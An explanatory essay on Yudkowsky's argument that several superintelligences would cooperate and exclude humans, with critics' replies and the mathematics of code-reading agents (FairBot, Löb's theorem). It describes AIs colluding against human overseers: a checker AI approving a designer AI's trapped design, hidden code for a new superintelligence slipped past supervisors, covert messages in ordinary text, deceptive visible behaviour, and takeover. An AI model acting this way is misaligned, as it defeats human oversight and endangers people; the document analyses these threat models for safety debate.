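# Would superintelligent AIs fight one another? Yudkowsky's argument and its critics

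## Background: what it would mean to have several superintelligences

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would far exceed humans at nearly every mental task, including strategy and engineering. Several companies are trying to build it, so the world may end up with more than one. These superintelligences might agree to divide the planet, or each might try to destroy the others first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that they would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Some critics expect war instead, and others expect a balance of power in which humans keep a place.

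The dispute mixes three questions: whether there will be more than one superintelligence, whether they would fight, and what would happen to humans. Answering one does little to answer the others. Two AIs could never fight and still take all the land and energy that people depend on. They could also go to war and wreck the planet in the process, or hold each other in check and leave people alone. A single AI could treat people well or kill them, depending on its goals.

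### The basic terms

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. The board game Go gives a small example of such a gap. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to beating any human, without studying any human games. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage in diplomacy and weapons design.

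A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that describes what an agent tries to bring about. If an AI's function counts diamonds, the AI prefers a world with a thousand diamonds to a world with ten, whatever else the two worlds contain. The size of the numbers matters when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that can have 10 units for certain or a 2% chance of 1,000 takes the gamble, because the gamble is worth 20 on average. Yudkowsky used numbers like these in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). An AI that cares nothing for humans and alone holds some overwhelming technology might get 10 units from sharing it and trading, and 1,000 from taking over the universe, so it would take over. An AI whose utility function gave great weight to human welfare could act quite differently given the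 same opportunity.

A singleton is a single agent or agreed authority that controls the world and has no rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a singleton could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Even a moral code could qualify, if enough agents followed it and enforced it on the rest. Ten superintelligences that bound themselves to a treaty none could break would together form a singleton, so peace among many AIs can lead to a single authority, as conquest by one would. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because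 human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to states and international bodies.

A multipolar outcome is a world in which several independent superintelligences hold comparable power. For example, four companies might each run a superintelligence, with none able to overpower the rest. The word "multipolar" comes from the study of international relations. Scholars there call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar if it has one, two or more centres of power, respectively (EA Forum wiki, 2021). Writers on AI often use "multipolar" even when there are only two superintelligences.

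A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to defeat all rivals together. Readers argued over two historical examples in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's work. One reader pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that the conquests depended heavily on disease and large numbers of local allies. The same reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. A sceptic replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and could have survived losing a few cities.

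The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination requires more than the ability to destroy. An AI that wiped out both humanity and itself would not have had a decisive advantage.

### One AI or many: the 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about how fast AI would improve and whether one system would get far ahead of all the others.

Yudkowsky's case starts with feedback. People improve their tools, but the brains they use to do it stay much the same. An AI that can rewrite its own program can also improve its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this to a bond. An investor who never reinvests the interest gets the same sum every year, so the total after time t is y = m·t. An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds earns in proportion to the total, so dy/dt = m·y and the total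 grows exponentially, as e^(m·t). Yudkowsky expected an AI to close a whole chain of such feedback loops at once. He thought that the process would either peter out or accelerate sharply, which he called "FOOM", because growth at a pace that humans could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

One reader objected that m can take any value, so the equation does not distinguish slow from fast. That is right about the equation, but Yudkowsky did not limit his argument to one speed. He said his point would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^17 steps in that time, and about 10^15 in a week.

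Speed alone would not put one AI ahead if all of them sped up together. Yudkowsky therefore argued that each AI would keep the compounding gains from its own discoveries, because AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, their thoughts are in effect in different languages, even if both run the same code. Sharing would be harder still between AIs with different designs, and an AI can change its own code far more easily than it can adapt the change for another AI's.

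He did not think every technology worked this way. Where progress is smooth, no developer wins everything, even if developers keep secrets. Where it is somewhat steep, a secretive leader can pull ahead, but developers who share their advances stay roughly level. He put nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules, in that group. He thought AI progress had cliffs, so that even if developers shared everything up to a certain day, the next discovery would still give one of them the option of taking over the world.

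Hanson doubted both the speed and the isolation, citing the engineer Douglas Engelbart as a historical example. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help a team build still better tools. Six years later his group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Engelbart had predicted the future with remarkable accuracy, but his team did not gain a dominant position. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

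Hanson expected the same of AI. He distinguished a system's architecture, its few most basic design choices, from its content, the many smaller parts and knowledge that fill it. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and developers adopt common standards that make content easy to share, the whole industry could grow very fast without one project pulling far ahead. A lone winner would need many powerful architectural insights close together. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson called nowhere near enough. He estimated that a takeover would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude.

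In his reply, Yudkowsky expected that an AI would reach a critical point after some years of work, and would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology. Hanson's figure of a million is six orders of magnitude, the top of that range. The two disagreed about how many insights remained to be found and about how much of a lead an AI would need to win.

Much of what has happened since looks more like Hanson's picture. Several companies build leading systems by similar methods, and those systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense. But Yudkowsky was predicting what happens once an AI can do AI research better than people can, so a close race before that point is compatible with his prediction.

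In the debate, Yudkowsky also remarked that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun one another than that AIs as a group will not outrun people. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating humans. Either could be right about the fate of humans and wrong about the number of AIs.

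### Why there might be many

Whether a leading AI pulls far ahead of its rivals depends on how much earlier it started and how long a self-improving AI takes to double its capability. Suppose the leader starts g months before its nearest rival, and each doubles its capability every T months after starting. Once both have started, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2^(g/T). With a three-month gap, that factor is about 8,000 if capability doubles every week and 1.4 if it doubles every six months.

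Developers commonly take three to six months to train a new model. If each improvement needs a new training run and yields about one doubling, the leader's margin stays small. An AI might improve faster, for instance by rewriting the software around its trained network or by learning new skills as it works, as people do. Nobody knows how large these gains would be.

The calculation also assumes that the leader's capability keeps doubling at a steady rate, but returns to intelligence may diminish. The scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to the resources spent on training it, suggest that they do, since each equal cut in error requires roughly a doubling of resources. Suppose that capability y follows dy/dt = m·√y, so that a more capable AI improves faster, but less than in proportion to its capability. Starting from near zero, capability then grows as (m·t/2)². A leader with a three-month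 head start is four times as capable as its rival six months after the leader starts, but only 1.2 times as capable after three years. However, computer chips improved exponentially for decades under Moore's law, and the evidence for diminishing returns comes largely from research that people did, which may be a poor guide to research by superintelligences.

Hardware also limits how fast an AI could improve itself. Early accounts of runaway self-improvement assumed that an AI would think at the speed of a processor, billions of steps a second. Current models produce at most a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and the larger ones are slower. New chips, power supplies and data centres take months or years to build, however intelligent the designer is.

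A leader must also use its intelligence to take control before the others catch up. The quickest way is probably a cyberattack on the computers where rivals train their systems, either to delete the models or to insert faults that are hard to find. Rivals a few months behind would have strong AIs of their own to guard against this. Taking control through elections or markets would be slower, and few leads would last long enough.

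The largest AI would have the most to invest, and it might escape the internal quarrels that slow down large human organisations, so even a small lead could compound into victory. Rivals who foresaw this would have a reason to form a coalition, since a leader that could beat any one of them might not be able to beat several at once. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, the leading empire keeps extending its lead against computer opponents, but human opponents gang up on it, and long games tend to settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength that fight without end. Players of a game care only about winning, though, while AIs might have more to gain from growth than from each other's defeat. And if the leader grew fast enough, a coalition could not form in time.

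At the end of 2026, the leading developers are close in capability. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models, which anyone can download, trail by some months. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders cannot measure the true gap. Gaps of a few months favour an outcome with several superintelligences rather than one, unless self-improvement becomes much faster than the current training cycle.

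### The prisoner's dilemma and early strikes

If there are several superintelligences, each has to decide how to treat the others. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of how that can go wrong. In this game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Suppose two AIs, A and B, have agreed not to build weapons against each other. Cooperating means keeping the agreement, and defecting means secretly building weapons. Each cell gives A's utility and then B's.

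| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by cheating. A does better by cheating in both cases, so A cheats. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1, though both would have got 3 by keeping the agreement. Neither has made a mistake, and more intelligence would not by itself change the payoffs.

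Different rules might change the outcome. In this version A and B choose once, at the same time, and neither can inspect the other or bind itself. In the 2008 posts that he and Hanson collected, Yudkowsky mentioned treaties that AIs could enforce by examining each other's source code, and his claim that superintelligences would cooperate relies on mechanisms of this kind. The payoffs are also disputable. If a war would ruin most of what the winner hoped to take, cheating on a peaceful partner might bring 2 instead of 5. A would then prefer to keep the agreement as long as it expected B to do so, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

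An AI that fears its rival may also consider striking early, either preventively, because it expects the rival to grow stronger, or preemptively, because it believes the rival is about to attack. Had the United States bombed Soviet cities in 1946, when it alone had atomic weapons, the strike would have been preventive, because the danger lay in the bombs that the Soviet Union would later build. An AI that attacks because its rival will open a far larger data centre next year also acts preventively. If it attacks because it has found the rival's sabotage code in its own power supply, ready to run, it acts preemptively. Good information about a rival's plans can remove the reason for a preemptive strike, but it may not remove the reason for a preventive one, since an AI can be certain that its rival is peaceful today and still fear what that rival will be able to do in a year.

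## Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligences would cooperate and exclude humans

Yudkowsky put the argument most briefly in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He wrote that in a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences, each with a different utility function, the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that the 20 work together and leave people out. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that no participant has a reason to abandon. He was answering people who hoped to stay safe by building several AIs with different goals and playing them off against one another.

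The one reason the list gives, in parentheses, is that humans cannot reason reliably about the code of superintelligences. Yudkowsky explained more of his argument over the next three years, in public exchanges with critics and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI. MIRI staff also assembled a long online supplement to the book. The account below combines these sources.

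1. War between superintelligences would waste resources that all of them want.
2. Each of them can foresee this.
3. They can inspect or predict one another well enough to know who will keep a promise.
4. They therefore divide the world by agreement instead of fighting.
5. Humans can neither take part in the inspection nor enforce a share of their own, so the agreement gives them nothing.

Yudkowsky supports some of these steps much better than others. He describes several ways in which AIs might come to trust each other, and he argues at length that they would have no use for people. He mostly assumes that war would be wasteful and that superintelligences would act on that knowledge. He says very little about how 20 AIs would agree on the size of each share, though a quarrel over shares could start a war even among AIs that all prefer peace.

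### What the AIs would gain from a settlement

Suppose one superintelligence wants to make as many paperclips as possible and another wants staples, goals of the kind writers on AI use as stock examples of something an AI might value and people would not. The two AIs are equally strong, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything they could use. Each has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 0.5 × 80%, or 40% of the original resources, from a war. An equal split gives each 50%, so both do better by splitting, even though neither cares what the other wants.

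Yudkowsky made this point in 2022 in an exchange with Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. He said that AIs do not need similar goals to cooperate, and that they can gain from cooperating unless their utility functions are exact opposites or are related in some equally strange way.

Exact opposites are different because they produce a constant-sum game, in which the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome and one side can gain only what the other loses. The paperclip AI and the staples AI are not in that position:

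| Outcome | Paperclip AI | Staples AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI gets everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Staples AI gets everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are destroyed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual destruction would leave both AIs with nothing, so both would give up a lot to avoid it. The paperclip AI would even accept a 99% chance that the staples AI takes everything and a 1% chance that it does so itself. This changes if its rival instead wants as few paperclips as possible. The winner's payoff is then 1 and the loser's is −1. A coin toss for the universe is worth 0 to each side, the same as mutual destruction, so neither has anything to gain from peace.

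People might try to build two AIs with opposite goals so that they could never conspire. Yudkowsky thought this would take far more control over an AI's goals than developers have. A critic answered that reversing a goal is mathematically easy. That is true of a goal written as a formula, but developers shape an AI's goals indirectly, by training a huge neural network, and the network contains no formula for the goal that they could negate.

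The same critic doubted that mutual destruction belongs in the table. He argued that wars usually have winners and that sooner or later one AI will be able to overpower the others with little loss to itself, so every alliance among them is temporary. This is a serious objection to a truce that leaves each AI free to keep growing. It has less force against merging, which leaves no rival to overpower because the two AIs replace themselves with one jointly built AI that serves an agreed mixture of their goals.

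### How they could come to trust each other

Even when both AIs prefer a deal to a war, each needs to know that the other will not cheat. *AGI Ruin* gives an example of how they might get that assurance. People do not trust an AI that designs molecular machines, so they have a different AI check its designs. The designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The people expect the checker to expose any trap, because a universe full of staples has no value to the checker.

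Yudkowsky argues that the designer and the checker would conspire anyway. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any agent that checks its designs and lets them through, which it can do without knowing what the checker wants. The checker examines how the designer reasons, confirms that the commitment is real, and approves a design that allows the designer to take over. Each then gets half the universe instead of none of it. The plot works only if the checker can verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks no human-level mind could do.

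Once it has approval, the designer could keep everything for itself. To rule this out, Yudkowsky relies on logical decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that others can examine and predict. If the checker approves only designers whose reasoning will lead them to share, a designer that would cheat later never gets approval. Researchers have proved that some simple programs can cooperate by reading each other's code.

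Yudkowsky also describes a plot that does not depend on the theory. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in one of its designs. This new AI is built to divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The human supervisors do not notice the code. The checker can read it, and the new AI enforces the split once it is running, so the designer and the checker do not have to trust each other.

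MIRI's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the book's supplement, proposes several ways AIs could come to trust each other. They might inspect each other's minds to see whether a promise is honest, or redesign their minds if they are too hard to read. They might jointly oversee the construction of a third AI that both trust to represent them, or fuse their minds. MIRI concedes that this would be a lot of trouble but argues that being sure about a partner would bring enormous benefits.

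AIs might be able to predict each other even if they could not inspect each other. Yudkowsky told Drexler that a superintelligence could simulate a range of minds that its counterpart might have, and cooperate if enough of them would cooperate in return. Some of his allies add that good reasoners grow more alike as they improve, because there is a best course of action for any given situation and goal, and better reasoners come closer to finding it. Two old friends questioned separately by police may invent the same alibi because each can guess what the other would say, and two superintelligences might similarly conspire without communicating.

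Similar reasoning alone is not enough, however. Two nearly perfect chess programs would predict each other very well and still play to win, because neither can gain from cooperating. An AI also has no reason to cooperate with a rival that it expects to cooperate whatever it does. Prediction supports a deal only if both AIs have something to gain and each one's choice depends on what it predicts the other will do.

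These mechanisms would produce trust if they worked, but it is much less certain that they would work between AIs of the kind that companies now build. *AGI Ruin* stresses how alien such AIs are to people, noting that nobody knew what GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was thinking. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIs would not share discoveries because they would be alien to each other too. If so, they would also find it harder to inspect each other. A superintelligence would study a rival's network far better than human researchers can, and confirming one promise takes less understanding than absorbing everything the rival knows. But the rival would also be a superintelligence, and might be just as good at hiding things.

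### Drexler's doubts about collusion

In 2022 Drexler objected that researchers were dismissing promising ideas because they assumed that clever AIs would always collude. He said they would need something like a theorem to rule those ideas out. Yudkowsky agreed that there would probably be no formal proof. He wrote that the possible minds must include one set of 20 superintelligences in which one betrays the others, and another in which all 20 cooperate with one another and with humanity. He doubted that present training methods could find those sets before it was too late. He also granted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what such AIs could do to protect the world from stronger ones six months later.

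Yudkowsky claims that very capable AIs would probably cooperate with one another and exclude humans. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) rejects the stronger claim that high-level AIs will inevitably collude, and lists the conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The rest can still succeed | The plot fails |
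| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | All know it, and know that the others do | Each knows only its own part |

Developers have commercial reasons to create the conditions on the right. For example, they get better answers from several different systems that criticise each other, and they can run a fixed model on each problem separately, with no memory of the last one.

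Drexler is writing about AIs that answer questions inside a structure that people have designed. Twenty independent superintelligences would face very different conditions. They could talk freely, and they would deal with each other repeatedly and watch each other closely. If 15 of them agreed to take the world's resources, the other five might not be able to stop them by refusing. Their number and their different goals would count against collusion, but most of the conditions on the list favour it. AIs that fail to conspire against humans also need not be at war with each other, since they might compete as rival companies do.

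### An argument from who talks to whom

Many readers find the idea of deals between minds that never communicate too strange to believe. One of Yudkowsky's allies worked out a simpler version of the argument that doesn't rely on the special decision theory or on reading code. Powerful people who hate each other often manage to exploit weaker people together, as oligarchs do and rival colonial powers did. On this account, they can do so because they talk to each other more often and more precisely than they talk to their victims.

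Suppose two industrial nations want a tribe's land. They are old enemies and have nothing in particular against the tribe. One member of the tribe sees a chance to play them off against each other. He knows where the ore is, so he offers to guide one nation to it and lead the other into a trap, and he asks only for protection in return. The offer is sensible, and the nation's envoys take it home to consider.

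The envoys meet their enemies many times before they see the tribesman again, and they are also negotiating over trade and borders. At one meeting they win a small point by hinting that the tribe dislikes the other side. This makes the other side suspicious, so the trap is less likely to work and the tribesman's offer is worth less. After a few more rounds, both nations know what he is planning. The enemy then makes a counter-offer worth more than anything the tribe has, and the two nations divide the land. Neither nation needed to trust the other much. The tribe lost because nobody spoke for it at most of the meetings.

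Superintelligences would have a much larger advantage of this kind. They could exchange a thousand proposals in the time a person needs to read one, and they could hide messages in ordinary text that only another superintelligence would notice.

The story is much better evidence that AIs would exclude humans than that they would keep the peace with one another. Its two nations remain enemies and may go to war the following year. The story also allows a better outcome for humans than Yudkowsky expects, since a weak party that negotiates badly can still get something. People would get nothing only if the AIs also had no use for them and didn't care about them.

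### Why humans would get no share

Hanson suggests that AIs would spare humans to protect their own property rights. MIRI replies that AIs can respect each other's property without respecting ours. If a farmer takes eggs from a hen in his own barn, his neighbours do not conclude that he will steal from them next. Likewise, an AI that took human property would not alarm the other AIs, because they would all understand that respect for property extends only to AIs. They would also all gain by excluding humans, since there would be more to divide.

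MIRI also imagines a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice, which vote by running across a board with options written on it. It is easy to predict that the mice would not stay in charge for long, though nobody can say when the human inhabitants would change the laws or what the new laws would be. The comparison is fair if superintelligences would be as far above people as people are above mice, but it is much weaker if people could still do serious damage.

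In 2023, a critic of Yudkowsky compared superintelligences to prosecutors and defence lawyers, who speak the same jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet do not join forces against everyone else. The critic added that the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky answered that lawyers cannot casually exterminate the rest of the population. The critic replied that they would not want to even if they could, because it would leave them worse off and go against their values. Yudkowsky agreed about the lawyers, but said that nobody has solved the problem of building an AI with such values, and that a coalition of AIs without them would have no reason to protect people.

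The critic's point is stronger if "lawyers" includes everyone who enforces the law. In many countries, police and soldiers together could overpower the rest of the population, but they usually do not. However, they have families among that population and depend on its work, while superintelligences might have no such ties to humans.

Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that superintelligences would not leave people alone just because the Earth is small. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. If superintelligences surrounded the Sun with solar collectors to capture all of its energy, they would give up only that fraction of the energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that gives him no reason to do it.

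Yudkowsky argues that the gains from trade would not give superintelligences a reason to keep humans alive. According to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. The more productive one needs 26 hours to make them alone, and the other needs 50. If the more productive country makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, the two need only 25 and 45 hours. But the law assumes that both countries continue to exist. Horses could still do some useful work after cars arrived, but many were slaughtered because their work was worth less than their feed. A superintelligence would compare what people produce with what it could produce itself from the same land and sunlight.

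Human survival then depends on whether any of the AIs cares about people. Yudkowsky accepts that even slight concern would be enough, because keeping people alive takes so few resources. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, far less than the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* argues that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. But MIRI's *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* (Sable is the AI in the book's story) says that coordinating AIs would leave nothing for humans unless one of them already cared.

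That exception matters more as the number of AIs grows. Suppose each of 20 superintelligences has a 5% chance of caring about people enough to give up a little for them. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one cares is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If that AI had a twentieth of the Sun's output, it could leave the Earth its sunlight by giving up about one part in 110 million of its share. The chances are probably not independent, since developers train their AIs by similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. An AI might also care about people in a way that they would hate. Even so, a peaceful division among many AIs could be safer for humans than rule by one, because it would protect the share of any kind AI.

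### Could humans tip the balance?

Humans might also become allies of some AIs. In the exchange with Drexler, a critic of Yudkowsky pointed out that the logic of coalitions doesn't favor an alliance of AIs against humans over other alliances. If no two parties share a goal, an AI could just as well join with people against another AI. If some AIs cared about people to some extent, they might form one bloc with humans while the other AIs formed another.

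Suppose AI A and AI B each have a strength of 49, humans have 2, and any side with more than half of the total strength is certain to win. No party can win alone, and any two can beat the third, so the humans are as valuable an ally as either AI. One way to measure this is to let the parties join a coalition one at a time and note which one turns it into a winner, which is always the second to join. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a third of the power, even though each AI is more than 24 times as strong as the humans.

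Humans could then bargain for a larger share. If A offers them 10% of the world for their help, B can offer 20%, and A can raise its offer again. No division would be stable. If A and the humans agreed to split the world 60–40, B could win over the humans by offering 45% or A by offering 70%.

In a war, unlike in a vote, a side with 51% of the strength is not certain to win, and fighting destroys part of the prize. Suppose instead that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength, and that war again destroys a fifth of the prize. A has a 50% chance of beating B without human help and a 51% chance with it. Fighting alongside humans is then worth 0.51 × 80%, or 40.8% of the original prize, to A, even if the humans ask for nothing in return. An equal split with B is worth 50%, so A makes peace with B and ignores the humans.

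A small advantage might matter more than this. If the odds that A and the humans win are (51/49)ᵐ, a higher m means that a slight edge in strength decides more wars. When m is 1, they win 51% of the time, as before. War is worth more to A than an equal split only if m is at least 13, and at 13 A would still have almost nothing to give the humans. The humans would have a better case if they controlled something that total strength does not measure, such as the power supply to B's data centres. People control such things now, and would probably still control some of them when the first superintelligences appeared.

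Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that humans could not be a reliable partner even if their help were worth having. A could promise them a tenth of the world and then keep it all after the victory, and they could not tell in advance whether it would. *AGI Ruin* notes that an AI can choose its visible behaviour to deceive, so watching how it acts proves little. Yudkowsky told Drexler's side that if people understood A well enough to know it would keep its word, they would not need rival AIs at all. They could bargain with a single AI or, better still, build one they knew would cooperate.

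This requires more certainty than people usually have when they make deals. The Amish, a Christian community, can negotiate lower medical fees because hospitals believe that they will not sue. Hospitals can trust this without reading their minds because the community expels any member who starts a lawsuit. Humans might likewise ask an AI to pay them partly in advance, or help it only in stages. Such arrangements work as long as the AI would lose more by breaking the deal than by keeping it, which might no longer be true towards the end of a war that it was about to win.

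Humans could therefore help one AI defeat another and still end up with nothing. A clever AI might even prefer allies it can deceive over an equal partner that would insist on real guarantees. A war among superintelligences would not save people, who could die in it or be cheated by the winner.

### How much cooperation, and how soon?

Yudkowsky's examples involve AIs that can already verify each other's promises almost perfectly. But another critic has argued that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees, and there is no reason to expect it to be nearly unlimited from the start. Current AIs cannot merge their goals. Even copies of the same AI might not act as a single agent, since each copy could care more about its own future than about the others'. If AIs get better at coordinating only gradually, people will have time to notice and to press the AIs and their developers to limit this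 ability.

AIs and humans would also live under the same laws for a while. AIs that started out using contracts and courts might keep using them, because a legal system that everyone relies on is hard for any single member to change. Yudkowsky's allies answer that the AIs could change it together. Suppose several AIs obey human laws because each would lose a fight with humanity, and then one discovers a technology that could kill all the humans but not its rivals. It could use the technology and go on trading with the other AIs under whatever rules they agreed on. If the technology could kill its rivals too, the AI might already have bound itself never to use such a weapon against anyone who could verify that promise and had made the same one. That would protect the other AIs but not the humans. The AIs might need no new weapon if their combined power came to exceed humanity's. These scenarios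 require that the AIs overtake people at some point while still caring nothing for them, but they don't require a sudden jump in intelligence.

If war is wasteful, Yudkowsky's reasoning implies that the AIs should settle with humans too, as long as humans can still put up a fight. Suppose that the AIs together have 98% of the strength and humans have 2%, that their chances of winning match those shares, and that a war would destroy only 1% of the resources at stake. By fighting, the AIs would expect to get 0.98 × 99%, or about 97%. They would therefore do better under any settlement that left humans less than about 3%, and a small fraction of 3% of the solar system would be enough for everyone now alive. MIRI expects that humans could not put up a fight, since fast-thinking superintelligences would see people as little more than statues. If humans kept getting relatively weaker after a settlement,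 the AIs could also take back what they had conceded, unless something bound them to keep the deal.

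## What is proved about agents that read each other's code

Yudkowsky's argument depends on superintelligences being able to tell which promises their rivals will keep. Part of the support for his argument is mathematical. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma played by computer programs that read each other's code before moving. The programs play once, with no court to enforce a contract and no reputation to protect. Ordinary rational players would both defect under those conditions, but some of these programs provably cooperate.

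### Cooperating with an exact copy

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave this kind of game its standard definition. Two people each submit a program. Each program reads the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the two people receive the payoffs for that pair of moves. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither person could do better by submitting a different program while the other person's program stayed the same.

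The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it through three works older than Tennenholtz's, the earliest from 1984. CliqueBot must contain its own code to make the comparison. This is possible because programmers have long known how to write quines, programs that reproduce their own source, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains.

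With the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim), two CliqueBots earn 3 each. If A instead submits a program that defects, its code differs from CliqueBot's, so B's CliqueBot defects too and A gets 1. Unlike in the ordinary game, A's switch to defection changes B's move, because B's program reads A's code.

This cooperation is fragile. Adding a comment to one copy makes the two copies defect against each other, even though a comment doesn't affect how a program runs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that two CliqueBots written in different programming languages also defect. Superintelligences from different companies would have different code, so under CliqueBot's rule they would defect against each other. A list of approved partners would help only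 if someone had worked out beforehand which programs to include.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A sturdier program would look at what its opponent does and ignore how the code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, studies one called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, so mathematicians can code them as numbers and use PA to reason about what programs do.

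If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. This is because FairBot cooperates only after proving in PA that its opponent will cooperate.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Most people expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect, since each program seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

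Write □P for "P has a proof in PA", and PA ⊢ P to mean that PA proves P. Löb's theorem is then:

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

In words, if PA can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P", then PA can prove P itself. So PA can prove that statement only when it can prove P anyway, even though proofs are supposed to establish truth. For example, if PA could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the false statement 0 = 1.

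For two FairBots, let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first".

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. PA can prove line 3 from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A ∧ B.

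Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result, in an unpublished draft.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let M be "both programs cooperate", and let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then M". Suppose that Ψ has a proof. PA can check that proof, so PA proves both Ψ and that Ψ has a proof, and therefore proves M. By line 3, a proof of M makes M true. So if Ψ has a proof, M is true. This is what Ψ states, so the argument proves Ψ, and M follows.

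The proof depends only on the rule each program follows, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in somewhat different systems of axioms.

Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, each about to print its move. Neither can gain by printing D at the last moment, because a program that did this would not be FairBot, and its opponent would have read different code and defected. Logical decision theory, which Yudkowsky relies on, accounts for this link between a program's choice and what others read in its code. A theory that counts only the physical effects of the choice recommends printing D, which seems to collect 5 because nothing printed in one room can reach the other in time.

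### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the 5. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

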